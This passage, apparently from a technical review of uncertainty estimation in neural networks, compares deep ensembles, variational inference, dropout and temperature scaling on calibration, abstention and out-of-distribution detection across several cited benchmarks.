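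In a case study with real payoffs, Schneider and colleagues compared the scores of ten forecasting models with the profits from using them to sell a Belgian wind farm's electricity. The farm's operator sells a day ahead and has to bid by noon for every hour of the next day. If the farm produces more or less than the bid, the operator settles the difference at a separate balancing price. The study used a published bidding rule that starts from the forecast, adds or subtracts a margin that shrinks as the forecast's variance grows, and abstains when the variance is too high. Schneider and colleagues trained the models on data from June to November 2024 and applied the rule to December.

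The median τ with profit was −0.16 for the NLL, −0.24 for the ECE and −0.07 for the retention area, so choosing a model by any of these would have been slightly worse than guessing. Two of the new scores had a median τ of 0.16. Schneider and colleagues describe their alignment with profit as stable and positive, but when they resampled the days, the 5th to 95th percentile range was −0.16 to 0.38 for one score and −0.11 to 0.42 for the other. Data from one month at one wind farm are enough to show that standard scores can fail to predict profit, but are only weak evidence that the new scores do predict it.

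### Scores with stated costs

The new scores, called prior-weighted utility metrics, replace the hidden weighting with an explicit one. The user chooses a family of decisions, assigns a weight to each possible ratio of the loss from a missed positive to the loss from a false alarm, and averages the predictions' losses using those weights. For two-class decisions, Schneider and colleagues use a Beta(2, 10) distribution for c. At its median of 0.148, a missed positive counts 5.8 times as much as a false alarm, and 90% of the distribution's weight lies between ratios of 1.7 and 29. All such scores are proper scoring rules.

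Because the weighting is a choice, a researcher could pick one that favours a preferred method. Schneider and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by moving the peak of the true costs from c = 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 while leaving the score unchanged. The score's agreement with decision cost fell slightly at the larger shifts but remained among the best. They recommend reporting at least two of these scores for different decisions, alongside the NLL and ECE.

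The scores also evaluate only the final averaged probabilities, so they do not measure disagreement among an ensemble's members, which many users rely on to flag unfamiliar inputs. The study reports how well scores agree with costs, so it does not show whether ensembles make better decisions than variational approximations.

### Different winners on ImageNet

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) implemented nineteen methods and compared eighteen of them on ImageNet, starting each from the same pre-trained network. The methods included deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and last-layer Laplace, but no mean-field network. For methods that produce several predictions per image, they tried up to fourteen ways of combining the predictions into one uncertainty value and reported the best result, which gives these methods a small advantage.

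Most methods scored within 0.014 of an ordinary single network on AUROC for error detection. The clear exceptions were two evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities. They were considerably better at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones, but less accurate. Their advantage disappeared on the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which depends on accuracy as well as ranking. Only a few methods beat the single network on that measure, and nearly all were within 0.03 of each other.

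Mucsányi and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier study by Galil and colleagues (2023), which compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and varied the network design instead of the uncertainty method.

Different methods did best on ECE. Temperature scaling and Laplace were far better calibrated than the single network but no better at detecting errors. We would expect this from the two-model example, since both methods use held-out data to adjust their confidence.

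In a fourth test, the methods had to separate clean images from moderately blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones. The corrupted images still belong to the trained classes, so this is closer to detecting distribution shift than to OOD detection. The best method measured how far an image's internal features lay from those typical of each class. It had been tuned on corruptions of the same severity, and it lost its lead at the next level of severity. It was also the worst method for abstention, since some clean images are hard to classify and some corrupted ones are easy.

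Rankings also depended on the dataset. On nine of thirteen tasks, the rank correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results was 0.5 or less.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested splitting uncertainty into average entropy and disagreement. On ImageNet, the two parts ranked the images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.78 for every method that allows the split, including deep ensembles. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. If the same holds for text, the moderation site could not rely on the split to tell sarcastic comments from comments with new slang.

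### Abstention and unfamiliar images in one benchmark

A newer benchmark does include mean-field networks. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a software library and use it to test 23 methods on abstention and OOD detection. For abstention, they ranked images by the entropy of the averaged prediction and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of images declined. For OOD detection, they used each method's own measure of epistemic uncertainty, which for ensembles and sampled networks is the disagreement, and reported the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images. Near-OOD images show classes similar to the trained ones, and far-OOD images show clearly different material, such as textures. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

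| Method | ImageNet: abstention | ImageNet: near OOD | ImageNet: far OOD | CIFAR-10: abstention | CIFAR-10: near OOD | CIFAR-10: far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Mean-field | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
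| Last-layer variational | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.708 | 0.994 | 0.812 | 0.861 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

The deep ensemble beat all three variational methods in every column. It beat a single network by modest margins on abstention (0.008 on ImageNet and 0.004 on CIFAR-10) and by mostly larger margins on OOD detection. On ImageNet, ensemble methods took about 25 hours to train, compared with about 3 for a single model.

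The order of the methods below the ensemble depends on the task. On ImageNet, the mean-field network was second of these six at abstention but fifth at near-OOD detection, where it did worse than a single network. The temperature-scaled network had a lower abstention score than the unscaled network but higher OOD scores. Temperature scaling never changes a predicted label, so if both rows come from the same networks, the lower abstention score must come from a change in how inputs are ranked by confidence, which is possible with 1,000 classes.

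The mean-field network did better than a single network at abstention on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-10, probably because it trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 but started from pre-trained weights on ImageNet. Its ImageNet prior was centred on those weights and its initial spreads were very narrow, so it could hardly end up far from a good solution. Most text classifiers also start from pre-trained weights, so the ImageNet result is more relevant. The ensemble still came first among the six on ImageNet, even though its members shared the same pre-trained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. But the datasets and network designs also differed, and Hofman and colleagues generally took each method's settings from its original paper instead of tuning them.

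The measure of uncertainty can matter as much as the method. Hofman and colleagues reused the ten trained ensemble members, without further training, in the credal wrapper, which records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class and measures how much the entropy could vary within those limits. The far-OOD score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.928 to 0.952 and the near-OOD score on ImageNet rose from 0.783 to 0.800, but the abstention score on ImageNet fell from 0.935 to 0.930.

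They also replaced the entropy-based disagreement with a version that counts only disagreements about which class is most likely. The ensemble's near-OOD score on CIFAR-10 dropped from 0.901 to 0.799, because this version is exactly zero whenever all the members choose the same label, however much their probabilities differ. For abstention, the corresponding change made no difference to the ensemble's AURC on CIFAR-10 and raised it only from 6.55% to 6.76% on ImageNet. The mean-field network's AURC on ImageNet rose more, from 7.02% to 8.00%, about the same as Monte Carlo dropout's 7.95% with entropy.

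## Calibration under distribution shift in images, signals and tables

The view that deep ensembles give the best probabilities on shifted data rests largely on one comparison. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on clean data and tested them on increasingly corrupted inputs.

### Eighty versions of each test set

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each, making 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They tested an ordinary network with and without temperature scaling, a deep ensemble of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a mean-field network, and two methods that put randomness only in the last layer or just before it. They fitted the temperature on clean held-out images, as a user would have to. The sampling methods averaged 128 predictions per image.

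The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE over the corrupted versions, and the median NLL. The lower quartile mostly reflects mild corruption and the upper quartile mostly strong corruption.

| Method | CIFAR-10: ECE quartiles | CIFAR-10: NLL | ImageNet: ECE quartiles | ImageNet: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7%, 12.7%, 28.8% | 1.120 | 5.7%, 10.2%, 16.4% | 2.912 |
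| Temperature scaling | 2.2%, 4.9%, 18.0% | 0.871 | 3.1%, 7.2%, 12.9% | 2.837 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1%, 3.4%, 17.4% | 0.771 | 1.7%, 4.3%, 10.9% | 3.046 |
| Last-layer variational | 5.8%, 13.5%, 27.5% | 1.158 | 6.5%, 10.6%, 14.8% | 3.504 |
| Mean-field | 2.9%, 6.4%, 18.7% | 0.823 | not tested | not tested |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 3.1%, 3.7%, 11.0% | 0.653 | 2.2%, 3.2%, 5.3% | 2.446 |

Under strong corruption, the ensemble was clearly the best calibrated, and its upper-quartile ECE on ImageNet was about half that of dropout, the second best. Under mild corruption, it did not have this lead. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, dropout, temperature scaling and the mean-field network all had a lower ECE than the ensemble, perhaps because averaging made it slightly underconfident.

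Temperature scaling shows the opposite pattern. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was 2.2% at the lower quartile and 18.0% at the upper one. It still did better than the uncorrected network, but it lost most of the calibration it had achieved on clean images. Its single constant, fitted on clean images, cannot adapt to corrupted ones, whereas an ensemble's confidence falls when its members disagree about the class.

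The extra capacity of ten networks does not seem to explain the ensemble's better calibration, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong damage.

Good calibration did not always mean good predictions. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the ordinary network's median ECE, but its predictions were worse overall, with a higher NLL. Ovadia and colleagues did not tune the methods' settings on ImageNet as they did elsewhere, which may have hurt dropout.

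### Variational inference at small and large scale

The ranking was different when Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or shifted them sideways. The mean-field variational network had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on unaltered digits, but by far the best Brier score on strongly altered ones. It was also the least confident method overall and made the fewest high-confidence errors. The study's conclusion would have favoured variational inference if it had tested only digits.

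Mean-field inference was difficult to apply to larger networks. To get it working on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues gave distributions to the weights of only one layer in each block. They also removed batch normalisation (a standard step that rescales the values passed between layers), changed the activation function, learned the width of the prior from the data and tuned the starting values carefully. The mean-field results in the table therefore come from a partly random network with a different design. Its upper-quartile Brier score on CIFAR-10 was still second best at 0.604, behind the ensemble's 0.572 and ahead of dropout's 0.633.

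Mean-field variational inference was difficult to get working on ImageNet and on recurrent text networks, and the ImageNet comparison omits it. Training failed on a table of 37 million online advertisements, where the task was to predict clicks. The network's NLL was 7.479 at every quartile, compared with a median of 0.788 for an ordinary network, and its ECE was 25.4%. About a quarter of the advertisements got clicks, so these figures are consistent with a network that predicts "no click" with near certainty whatever the input.

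The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its reputation suggests, namely that ensembles outperformed the single-network methods that worked at scale in 2019. The last-layer methods were the weakest of these. The study does not show how a well-optimised variational network would have done on ImageNet. Later optimisers such as IVON removed much of the difficulty of optimising these networks, although Seligmann and colleagues usually found ensembles more accurate than an early version of IVON under realistic image shifts.

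### Giving every method its best temperature

A second objection concerns the scores. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, point out that comparing NLLs at the default temperature can produce almost any ranking of methods. Their remedy, the calibrated log-likelihood, treats the model and its temperature as one system:

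1. Split the test set at random into two halves.
2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest NLL on one half, and use it to compute the NLL on the other.
3. Swap the halves and average the two results.
4. Repeat with five random splits and average again.

The temperature is always chosen on different images from those used to evaluate it, and no training data have to be set aside. The table gives the resulting NLL on familiar images. All methods except the single network average ten predictions.

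| Network and dataset | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Mean-field | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.184 | 0.148 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.150 | not tested | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 0.144 | not tested | 0.146 | 0.107 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.127 | 0.095 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.797 | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.595 |
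| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.938 | not tested | 0.923 | 0.805 |

On three of the four CIFAR-10 networks, the single-network Bayesian methods were hardly better than an ordinary network with a well-chosen temperature. Much of their apparent advantage came from correcting overconfidence, which a single constant could also do. The exceptions were VGG16 and CIFAR-100, where the mean-field network was still meaningfully better.

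Part of the similarity may come from how Ashukha and colleagues trained the mean-field networks. Variational inference tends to underfit large networks, so they started from the weights of a trained network and multiplied the part of the divergence that governs the spreads by a factor between 0.001 and 0.00001, an extreme version of the cold posteriors described earlier. Such a small factor does little to keep the spreads wide, so the resulting network can hardly differ much from an ordinary one.

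The ensemble kept its lead in every row. To put the differences on one scale, Ashukha and colleagues calculated how many independently trained networks an ensemble would need to match each method. On ImageNet, 50 samples from the mean-field network matched an ensemble of 1.2 networks. On the CIFAR datasets, 100 samples matched an ensemble of between 1.3 and 2.6.

The ensemble's remaining advantage comes mostly from better prediction. Across all the methods tested, the calibrated log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, and on ImageNet the ensemble of ten cut the error rate from 23.9% to 20.9%, which temperature scaling cannot do. But other kinds of averaging can produce a similar gain. When Ashukha and colleagues averaged a single ImageNet network's predictions over 50 randomly cropped and flipped copies of each test image, its NLL fell from 0.938 to 0.805, the same as the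 ensemble of ten without augmentation. The mean-field network also reached 0.805 with this method, so its small lead over the ordinary network disappeared. The same method lowered the NLL of an ensemble of 50 from 0.788 to 0.739.

These tests cover only familiar images, and the method does not carry over directly to shifted ones. Finding the best temperature for blurred photographs requires labelled blurred photographs, which a user who has not foreseen the blur won't have. A realistic test would fit every method's temperature on clean data and then evaluate it on damaged data. Ovadia and colleagues did this for the ordinary network but not for the ensemble. An ensemble's best temperature on familiar data is typically below 1, so fitting it would raise the ensemble's confidence on damaged images too. Some of the ensemble's low ECE under strong shift may therefore come from underconfidence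 on clean data. Underconfidence explains its lower NLL less easily, because NLL also reflects accuracy.

### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

Unlike artificial blur, shifts in practice change several things at once, as when a laboratory applies a classifier to recordings made with someone else's equipment. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, tested this kind of shift on recordings of rodent sleep. Their classifiers label every four seconds of a brain and muscle recording as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained the classifiers on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice and used 36 more as the in-distribution test set.

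The five shifted test sets contained mice with narcolepsy, ordinary mice from two outside laboratories, mutant mice from one of those laboratories, and rats from a third. The outside laboratories also recorded one of the two brain signals from the surface of the brain instead of from deep inside it.

Sørensen and colleagues compared nine approximate Bayesian methods, including deep ensembles, on two small network designs, the purely convolutional U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, which adds a recurrent layer that carries information across time. The table shows the NLL for seven of the methods and the two baselines, with results under shift averaged over the five test sets. The fixed-spread method is a simpler variational approximation that gives every weight the same preset standard deviation and learns only the means. SWA, the basis of SWAG, uses the average of the weights from late in training without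 sampling around it.

| Method | U-Sleep: familiar | U-Sleep: shifted | CNN-GRU: familiar | CNN-GRU: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.185 | 0.460 | 0.157 | 0.396 |
| Mean-field | 0.213 | 0.415 | 0.172 | 0.390 |
| Fixed-spread variational | 0.181 | 0.473 | 0.148 | 0.356 |
| SWA | 0.141 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.396 |
| SWAG | 0.138 | 0.376 | 0.137 | 0.361 |
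| Last-layer Laplace | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.141 | 0.347 |
| MultiSWAG (ten members) | 0.133 | 0.311 | 0.136 | 0.352 |

The deep ensemble had the lowest NLL on shifted recordings with both U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, and temperature scaling again helped little. As on rotated digits, the mean-field network had a worse NLL than an ordinary network on familiar data and a better one on shifted data. Its improvement was 36% of the ensemble's with U-Sleep and 43% with CNN-GRU.

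Some methods that need only one full training run came closer to the ensemble. SWAG achieved 58% of the ensemble's improvement on U-Sleep and 82% on CNN-GRU. The fixed-spread method nearly matched the ensemble on CNN-GRU but was barely better than an ordinary network on U-Sleep, so a user would have had to test it before relying on it. Sørensen and colleagues chose each method's main setting by its F1 score on held-out familiar recordings. The variational methods might have done better if they had been tuned for good probabilities instead.

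The ensemble helps partly by protecting against an unlucky training run. With U-Sleep, the ordinary network's shifted NLL was 0.481 ± 0.149 (95% interval) over five runs. An average of ten runs depends much less on any one of them. The ensemble's published interval, ± 0.019, is too narrow because the resampled ensembles drew on the same pool of 20 networks. The mean-field network was also fairly stable, at ± 0.038.

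The ensemble improved abstention on shifted recordings, cutting the AURC from 0.054 to 0.027 with U-Sleep and from 0.055 to 0.036 with CNN-GRU. The mean-field network only reached 0.052 and 0.050, so its better probabilities did little to improve the choice of which answers to trust. Its entropy was also slightly worse than an ordinary network's at distinguishing shifted recordings from familiar ones. A random shifted recording had higher average entropy than a random familiar one 71% of the time with U-Sleep and 73% with CNN-GRU, compared with 81% for the ensemble with both.

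No method consistently helped find the windows on which two human scorers disagreed. This is expected if the scorers disagreed because the signals were ambiguous, since averaging over networks mainly reduces uncertainty from limited data.

The study shows that the ensemble's advantage extends beyond artificially corrupted images. However, the five shifted test sets are small, and four have eight recordings or fewer. Species, laboratory and equipment also change together, so the study doesn't show which of these changes the ensemble protects against.

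### Tables

In the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, the ensemble's least convincing result was on tabular data. They simulated shift in the advertising data by replacing category values with random ones. The ensemble's median NLL was far better than the ordinary network's (0.552 against 0.788), but its median ECE was slightly worse (10.0% against 9.7%). Dropout had the lowest median ECE, 8.5%, and a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than about 60% of the values were random. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE to 11.3%.

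Many current tabular classifiers are prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers pre-trained on millions of synthetic tables. At prediction time, such a network takes the user's labelled rows as context and predicts labels for new rows in one pass, without further training. Building an ensemble of these networks therefore requires repeating the pre-training.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles with IVON on four sizes of TabICLv2, a prior-data fitted network, using 30 real classification datasets. The pre-training tables had at most 1,024 rows. With 1,000 rows of context, averaging 64 IVON samples improved the NLL over IVON's mean network by 2.5% for the smallest size, but by only 0.2% for the largest. With 10,000 rows, a shift well outside the pre-training range, sampling from IVON's learned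 spread around one solution gave no gain at any size, and the NLL was very slightly worse.

Deep ensembles of eight members (four for the largest size) improved the NLL by 1.7% to 3.1% at 1,000 rows and by 1.8% to 2.8% at 10,000. These percentages are not directly comparable with IVON's because the baselines differ. The ensemble is compared with its average member, and by Jensen's inequality it cannot do worse. IVON is compared with a single good network, which sampling can easily fail to beat.

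In a second experiment with a harder baseline, Hülskamp and colleagues pre-trained eight full-size networks and tested them on 170 other datasets. The ensemble's NLL was 0.3592, compared with 0.3621 for the average member and 0.3605 for the best member, which they picked after seeing the results. The improvement over the best member was only about 0.4%, but it was statistically significant. Further training improved every member without shrinking the ensemble's lead over the average member.

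The members also disagreed more on unfamiliar kinds of table. Median disagreement was 0.0011 nats on datasets that resembled the pre-training tables and 0.0043 nats on datasets that were larger, had more columns or classes, or had test rows from later dates or different groups.

Hülskamp and colleagues trained each full-size member for only 27.5% as many steps as the official TabICLv2 network. On a public leaderboard that rates methods by pairwise comparisons, the individual members scored between 1460 and 1514, the ensemble 1552 and the official network 1575. The difference between the ensemble and the official network is within the margin of error. They estimated that the eight members together used about three times as much GPU time as the official network, but if trained in parallel would have finished in 37% of the time it took.

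## Detecting inputs that belong to no known class

A blurred photograph or a sleep recording from another laboratory still has a correct label among the classes the network was trained on. But the moderation site's classifier only needs to flag a Finnish comment as unfamiliar.

### From a score to a flag

OOD detection takes three steps:

1. Compute a score U(x) that should be higher for unfamiliar inputs, such as the entropy of the averaged prediction.
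2. Choose a threshold t using held-out familiar inputs.
3. Flag the input if U(x) ≥ t.

Suppose the site's operators score 2,000 ordinary English comments and set t so that 100 of them exceed it. They can then expect to flag about 5% of familiar comments by mistake. But they don't know in advance what unfamiliar comments will look like, so they can't work out what share of those they will catch.

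Researchers choose a dataset to stand in for unfamiliar inputs. They usually report the AUROC, which needs no threshold, and the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95), which is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Some papers swap the familiar and unfamiliar groups when they define FPR95, but a lower value is better either way.

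A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested an ensemble of five image networks on photographs of plants and animals outside its classes. One of the ensemble's scores had an AUROC of 0.917 but an FPR95 of 52%. If 100 of a site's 10,000 comments were unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 50%, set to catch 95 of them, would also flag 4,950 ordinary comments.

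### What each score misses

The same scores work for ensembles and variational approximations. The table shows three scores for a two-class classifier with two members (or two sampled networks).

| Probabilities of abuse | Maximum probability | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 |

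A sarcastic English comment might produce the first row. Maximum probability and entropy would both flag it, although it is familiar. Disagreement between members avoids this false alarm but misses a Finnish comment that leaves every member undecided. All three scores miss an unfamiliar comment that produces the last row.

Maximum probability and entropy rank inputs identically when there are two classes, but their rankings can differ when there are three. For example, the predicted distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum probability but entropies of 0.693 and 1.040.

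Disagreement can be large only when the individual members are fairly confident. The entropy of their average prediction cannot exceed ln K for K classes, so disagreement cannot exceed ln K minus the members' average entropy. With two classes and an average entropy of 0.6, for example, disagreement is at most 0.093.

### Agreement far from the data

Networks trained on the same data often agree even where there is no data to constrain them. This is because they have the same design and training method, so they tend to extrapolate in the same way.

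Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's logits eventually change linearly along any straight line away from the origin. Suppose the gap between two logits grows as 0.1r in one ensemble member and 0.2r in another, where r is the distance from the origin. At r = 10 the members give the leading class probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88, but at r = 100 both give it more than 0.9999, so their disagreement vanishes with distance. Members still disagree far from the origin only if their slopes have opposite signs. The same applies to networks drawn from a variational approximation.

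Grefsrud and colleagues observed this on synthetic points in a plane. Nearly all training points at a radius of 30 or more belonged to one class, so every ensemble member learned the same trend at the edge of the data. At test points with radii of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000, the spread of predictions was about zero for both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. A Gaussian process, which defines a probability distribution directly over functions, gave more uncertain predictions there. In the tails of one dataset, the networks' extrapolation happened to match the formula that generated the data, but their predictions would have been just as certain if the other class had reappeared further out.

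### Variational inference, dropout and ensembles compared

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty scores in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, but their results also allow a comparison of methods. They trained each method ten times on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers (SVHN) and clothing images (Fashion-MNIST). The ensemble had five members, while the mean-field network and dropout each averaged ten passes. The table gives the AUROC for two scores, disagreement and the generalised Hartley measure.

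| Unfamiliar images and score | Deep ensemble | Mean-field | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, disagreement | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.729 |
| House numbers, Hartley | 0.845 | 0.822 | 0.807 |
| Clothing, disagreement | 0.885 | 0.827 | 0.837 |
| Clothing, Hartley | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.858 |

Like the credal wrapper, the Hartley measure starts from each class's lowest and highest probability across the members. For every set Q of classes, it finds m(Q), the share of the probability that must fall in Q but that these limits do not assign to any smaller set within Q. It then sums m(Q) log₂|Q| over all the sets, where |Q| is the number of classes in Q. With two classes, this sum is the gap between the highest and lowest probability of abuse, so members that give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.8. With many classes, the measure becomes impractical because the number of sets doubles with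 each added class.

The ensemble was best in every row. On house numbers, however, changing the score mattered more than changing the method, as the mean-field network with the Hartley measure (0.822) beat the ensemble with ordinary disagreement (0.782).

The gap between methods was much wider on photographs of ships. Wang and colleagues trained on six types of ship and tested on ships from other image collections, so the test partly involves a distribution shift. When disagreement was used for detection, the ensemble scored 0.915, dropout 0.832 and the mean-field network 0.713.

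Some ensemble variants that need less compute did about as well as the full version. A masked ensemble, which gives each member a fixed subset of one network's units, scored 0.794 on house numbers, 0.893 on clothing and 0.915 on ships, using disagreement among members to detect unfamiliar inputs. So detection does not always require fully separate networks. The study did not include an ordinary single network, so it is unclear how much any of these methods improved on one.

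### Scores from the logits

The softmax discards information that may help detection. Logits of (3, 0) and (13, 10) give the same probabilities, but if inputs from known classes usually produce a top logit near 13, the first pair may come from an input that belongs to no known class.

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested scores that keep this information. They drew 500 networks from a mean-field approximation, averaged their logits, and scored each input by either the largest average logit or the distance to the k-th nearest training example in logit space. They also proposed an adjusted distance, which adds the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the average distance to the others.

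The table gives the AUROC averaged over four unfamiliar datasets. The digit classifiers were trained from scratch on 1,000 images, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained on 5,000 images, starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet.

| Score | Digits: ordinary | Digits: mean-field | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
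| Disagreement | – | 0.904 | – | 0.687 |
| Largest logit | 0.504 | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.854 | 0.865 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Adjusted distance | 0.870 | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.909 |

For mean-field networks, the largest logit beat both entropy and disagreement on average in both experiments. The plain distance did not, so only some logit scores have this advantage.

On digits, the mean-field network was also more accurate than the ordinary network (95% against 88%), which could explain part of its lead. But with 5,000 training digits, their accuracies were within a point of each other, and the mean-field network's average AUROC using entropy was still 0.956, against 0.794 for the ordinary network. The ordinary network was a weak baseline, though, since with 1,000 training digits its largest logit was no better than guessing at detecting unknown classes.

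With pre-trained weights, the mean-field network's lead almost disappeared, and disagreement among its sampled networks became a poor score for detecting unknown inputs. Raina and Schmah suspect the cause is the prior, a Gaussian centred on the pre-trained weights. If such a prior keeps the weight distributions narrow, the sampled networks hardly differ, so their predictions disagree little. The study did not include an ensemble, so it doesn't show whether five networks would have beaten 500 samples from one approximation.

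### Does disagreement explain the ensemble's advantage?

Xia and Bouganis doubt that it does. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine unfamiliar datasets, ranging from similar classes to medical images and random noise. One of their scores was the energy, −ln Σ exp(z_k), which is low when at least one logit z_k is large. The last column of the table covers only the unfamiliar classes most similar to the training classes.

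| Networks and score | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 | AUROC, similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: entropy | 0.860 | 62% | 0.782 |
| One: energy | 0.886 | 48% | 0.760 |
| Five: disagreement | 0.835 | 79% | 0.779 |
| Five: entropy of the average | 0.882 | 58% | 0.797 |
| Five: average of the entropies | 0.881 | 57% | 0.798 |
| Five: average of the energies | 0.902 | 43% | 0.776 |

Disagreement among five networks detected unfamiliar images less well than the entropy of a single network's predictions. Most of these images made the individual members uncertain, which left little room for disagreement because of the ceiling described above. The exception was a set of images that other researchers had picked because a trained network was confidently wrong about them. Individual members were more confident on these images, and disagreement was the best score.

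Xia and Bouganis offer a simpler explanation of why ensembles help. Each member is an imperfect detector, and different members miss different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. This is Jensen's inequality again, applied to whether an image is familiar instead of to its class label. The explanation implies that one can average any good detection score over the members, and averaging the energies gave the best overall result.

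Mutual information may be a poor measure of disagreement. Wang and colleagues found that a measure based on the distances between the members' predictions raised the ensemble's AUROC on house numbers from 0.782 to 0.833. But they did not compare it with the entropy of the members' average prediction, so it may still add nothing to that simpler score. In the probly benchmark, disagreement outperformed a single network's score, though only slightly on ImageNet's near-OOD images.

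### The prior over functions

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that even exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee good detection, so when a variational method detects poorly, its approximation of the posterior may not be the cause.

In one thought experiment, only two functions are possible, g and h, and they differ everywhere. The data come from g and cover a limited range of inputs. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on g, and uncertainty disappears everywhere, including at inputs far outside that range. This happens even though the inference is correct, because the prior ruled out every function that agrees with g on the data and differs from it elsewhere.

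A network's design and its prior over weights together determine a prior over functions. D'Angelo and Henning studied this in infinitely wide networks, which become Gaussian processes under a suitable prior and so allow exact inference for regression. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between the function's values at x and x′. After training, the variance at a new input x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − Σ β_i(x) k(x, x_i)

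where the x_i are the training inputs and the β_i depend on the data and on x. With the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), the first term is constant and the second is large only near training inputs. After one noise-free observation, the variance is 0.63 at a distance of l and 0.98 at 2l, where 1 is the prior variance. Uncertainty therefore rises as the data thin out, which is what a detector needs.

ReLU networks produce a different kernel, which does not depend only on the distance between inputs. In the extreme case of a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten. Observing f(x) exactly therefore also determines f(10x), so the posterior has no uncertainty at 10x, however unlike the training data that input is. With bias terms, f(x) no longer fully determines f(10x), but the prior variance still varies across inputs for reasons unrelated to the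 training data.

D'Angelo and Henning also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of ordinary width and found similar patterns of uncertainty. In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, the most uncertain digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain clothing image. This comparison of extremes shows that the groups overlap but gives little information about the average case.

A different prior can help, but one that generalises well may not give high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. When D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with a prior that assumed periodicity, the test error was 0.014, against 0.029 for the distance-based kernel. But the periodic model was confident far outside the data, as it should be if the pattern continues. Other methods impose a chosen prior over functions directly, but the user has to specify the inputs on which to impose it, and unfamiliar inputs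 are by definition hard to list.

The argument shows that Bayesian networks are not guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show that they detect them badly in practice. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, near-exact sampling with a standard prior was slightly better than a deep ensemble at separating CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers. The argument also gives no reason to prefer ensembles, because their members use the same architectures as Bayesian networks and can just as easily make the same predictions where there is no training data.

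### Shrinking disagreement in large models

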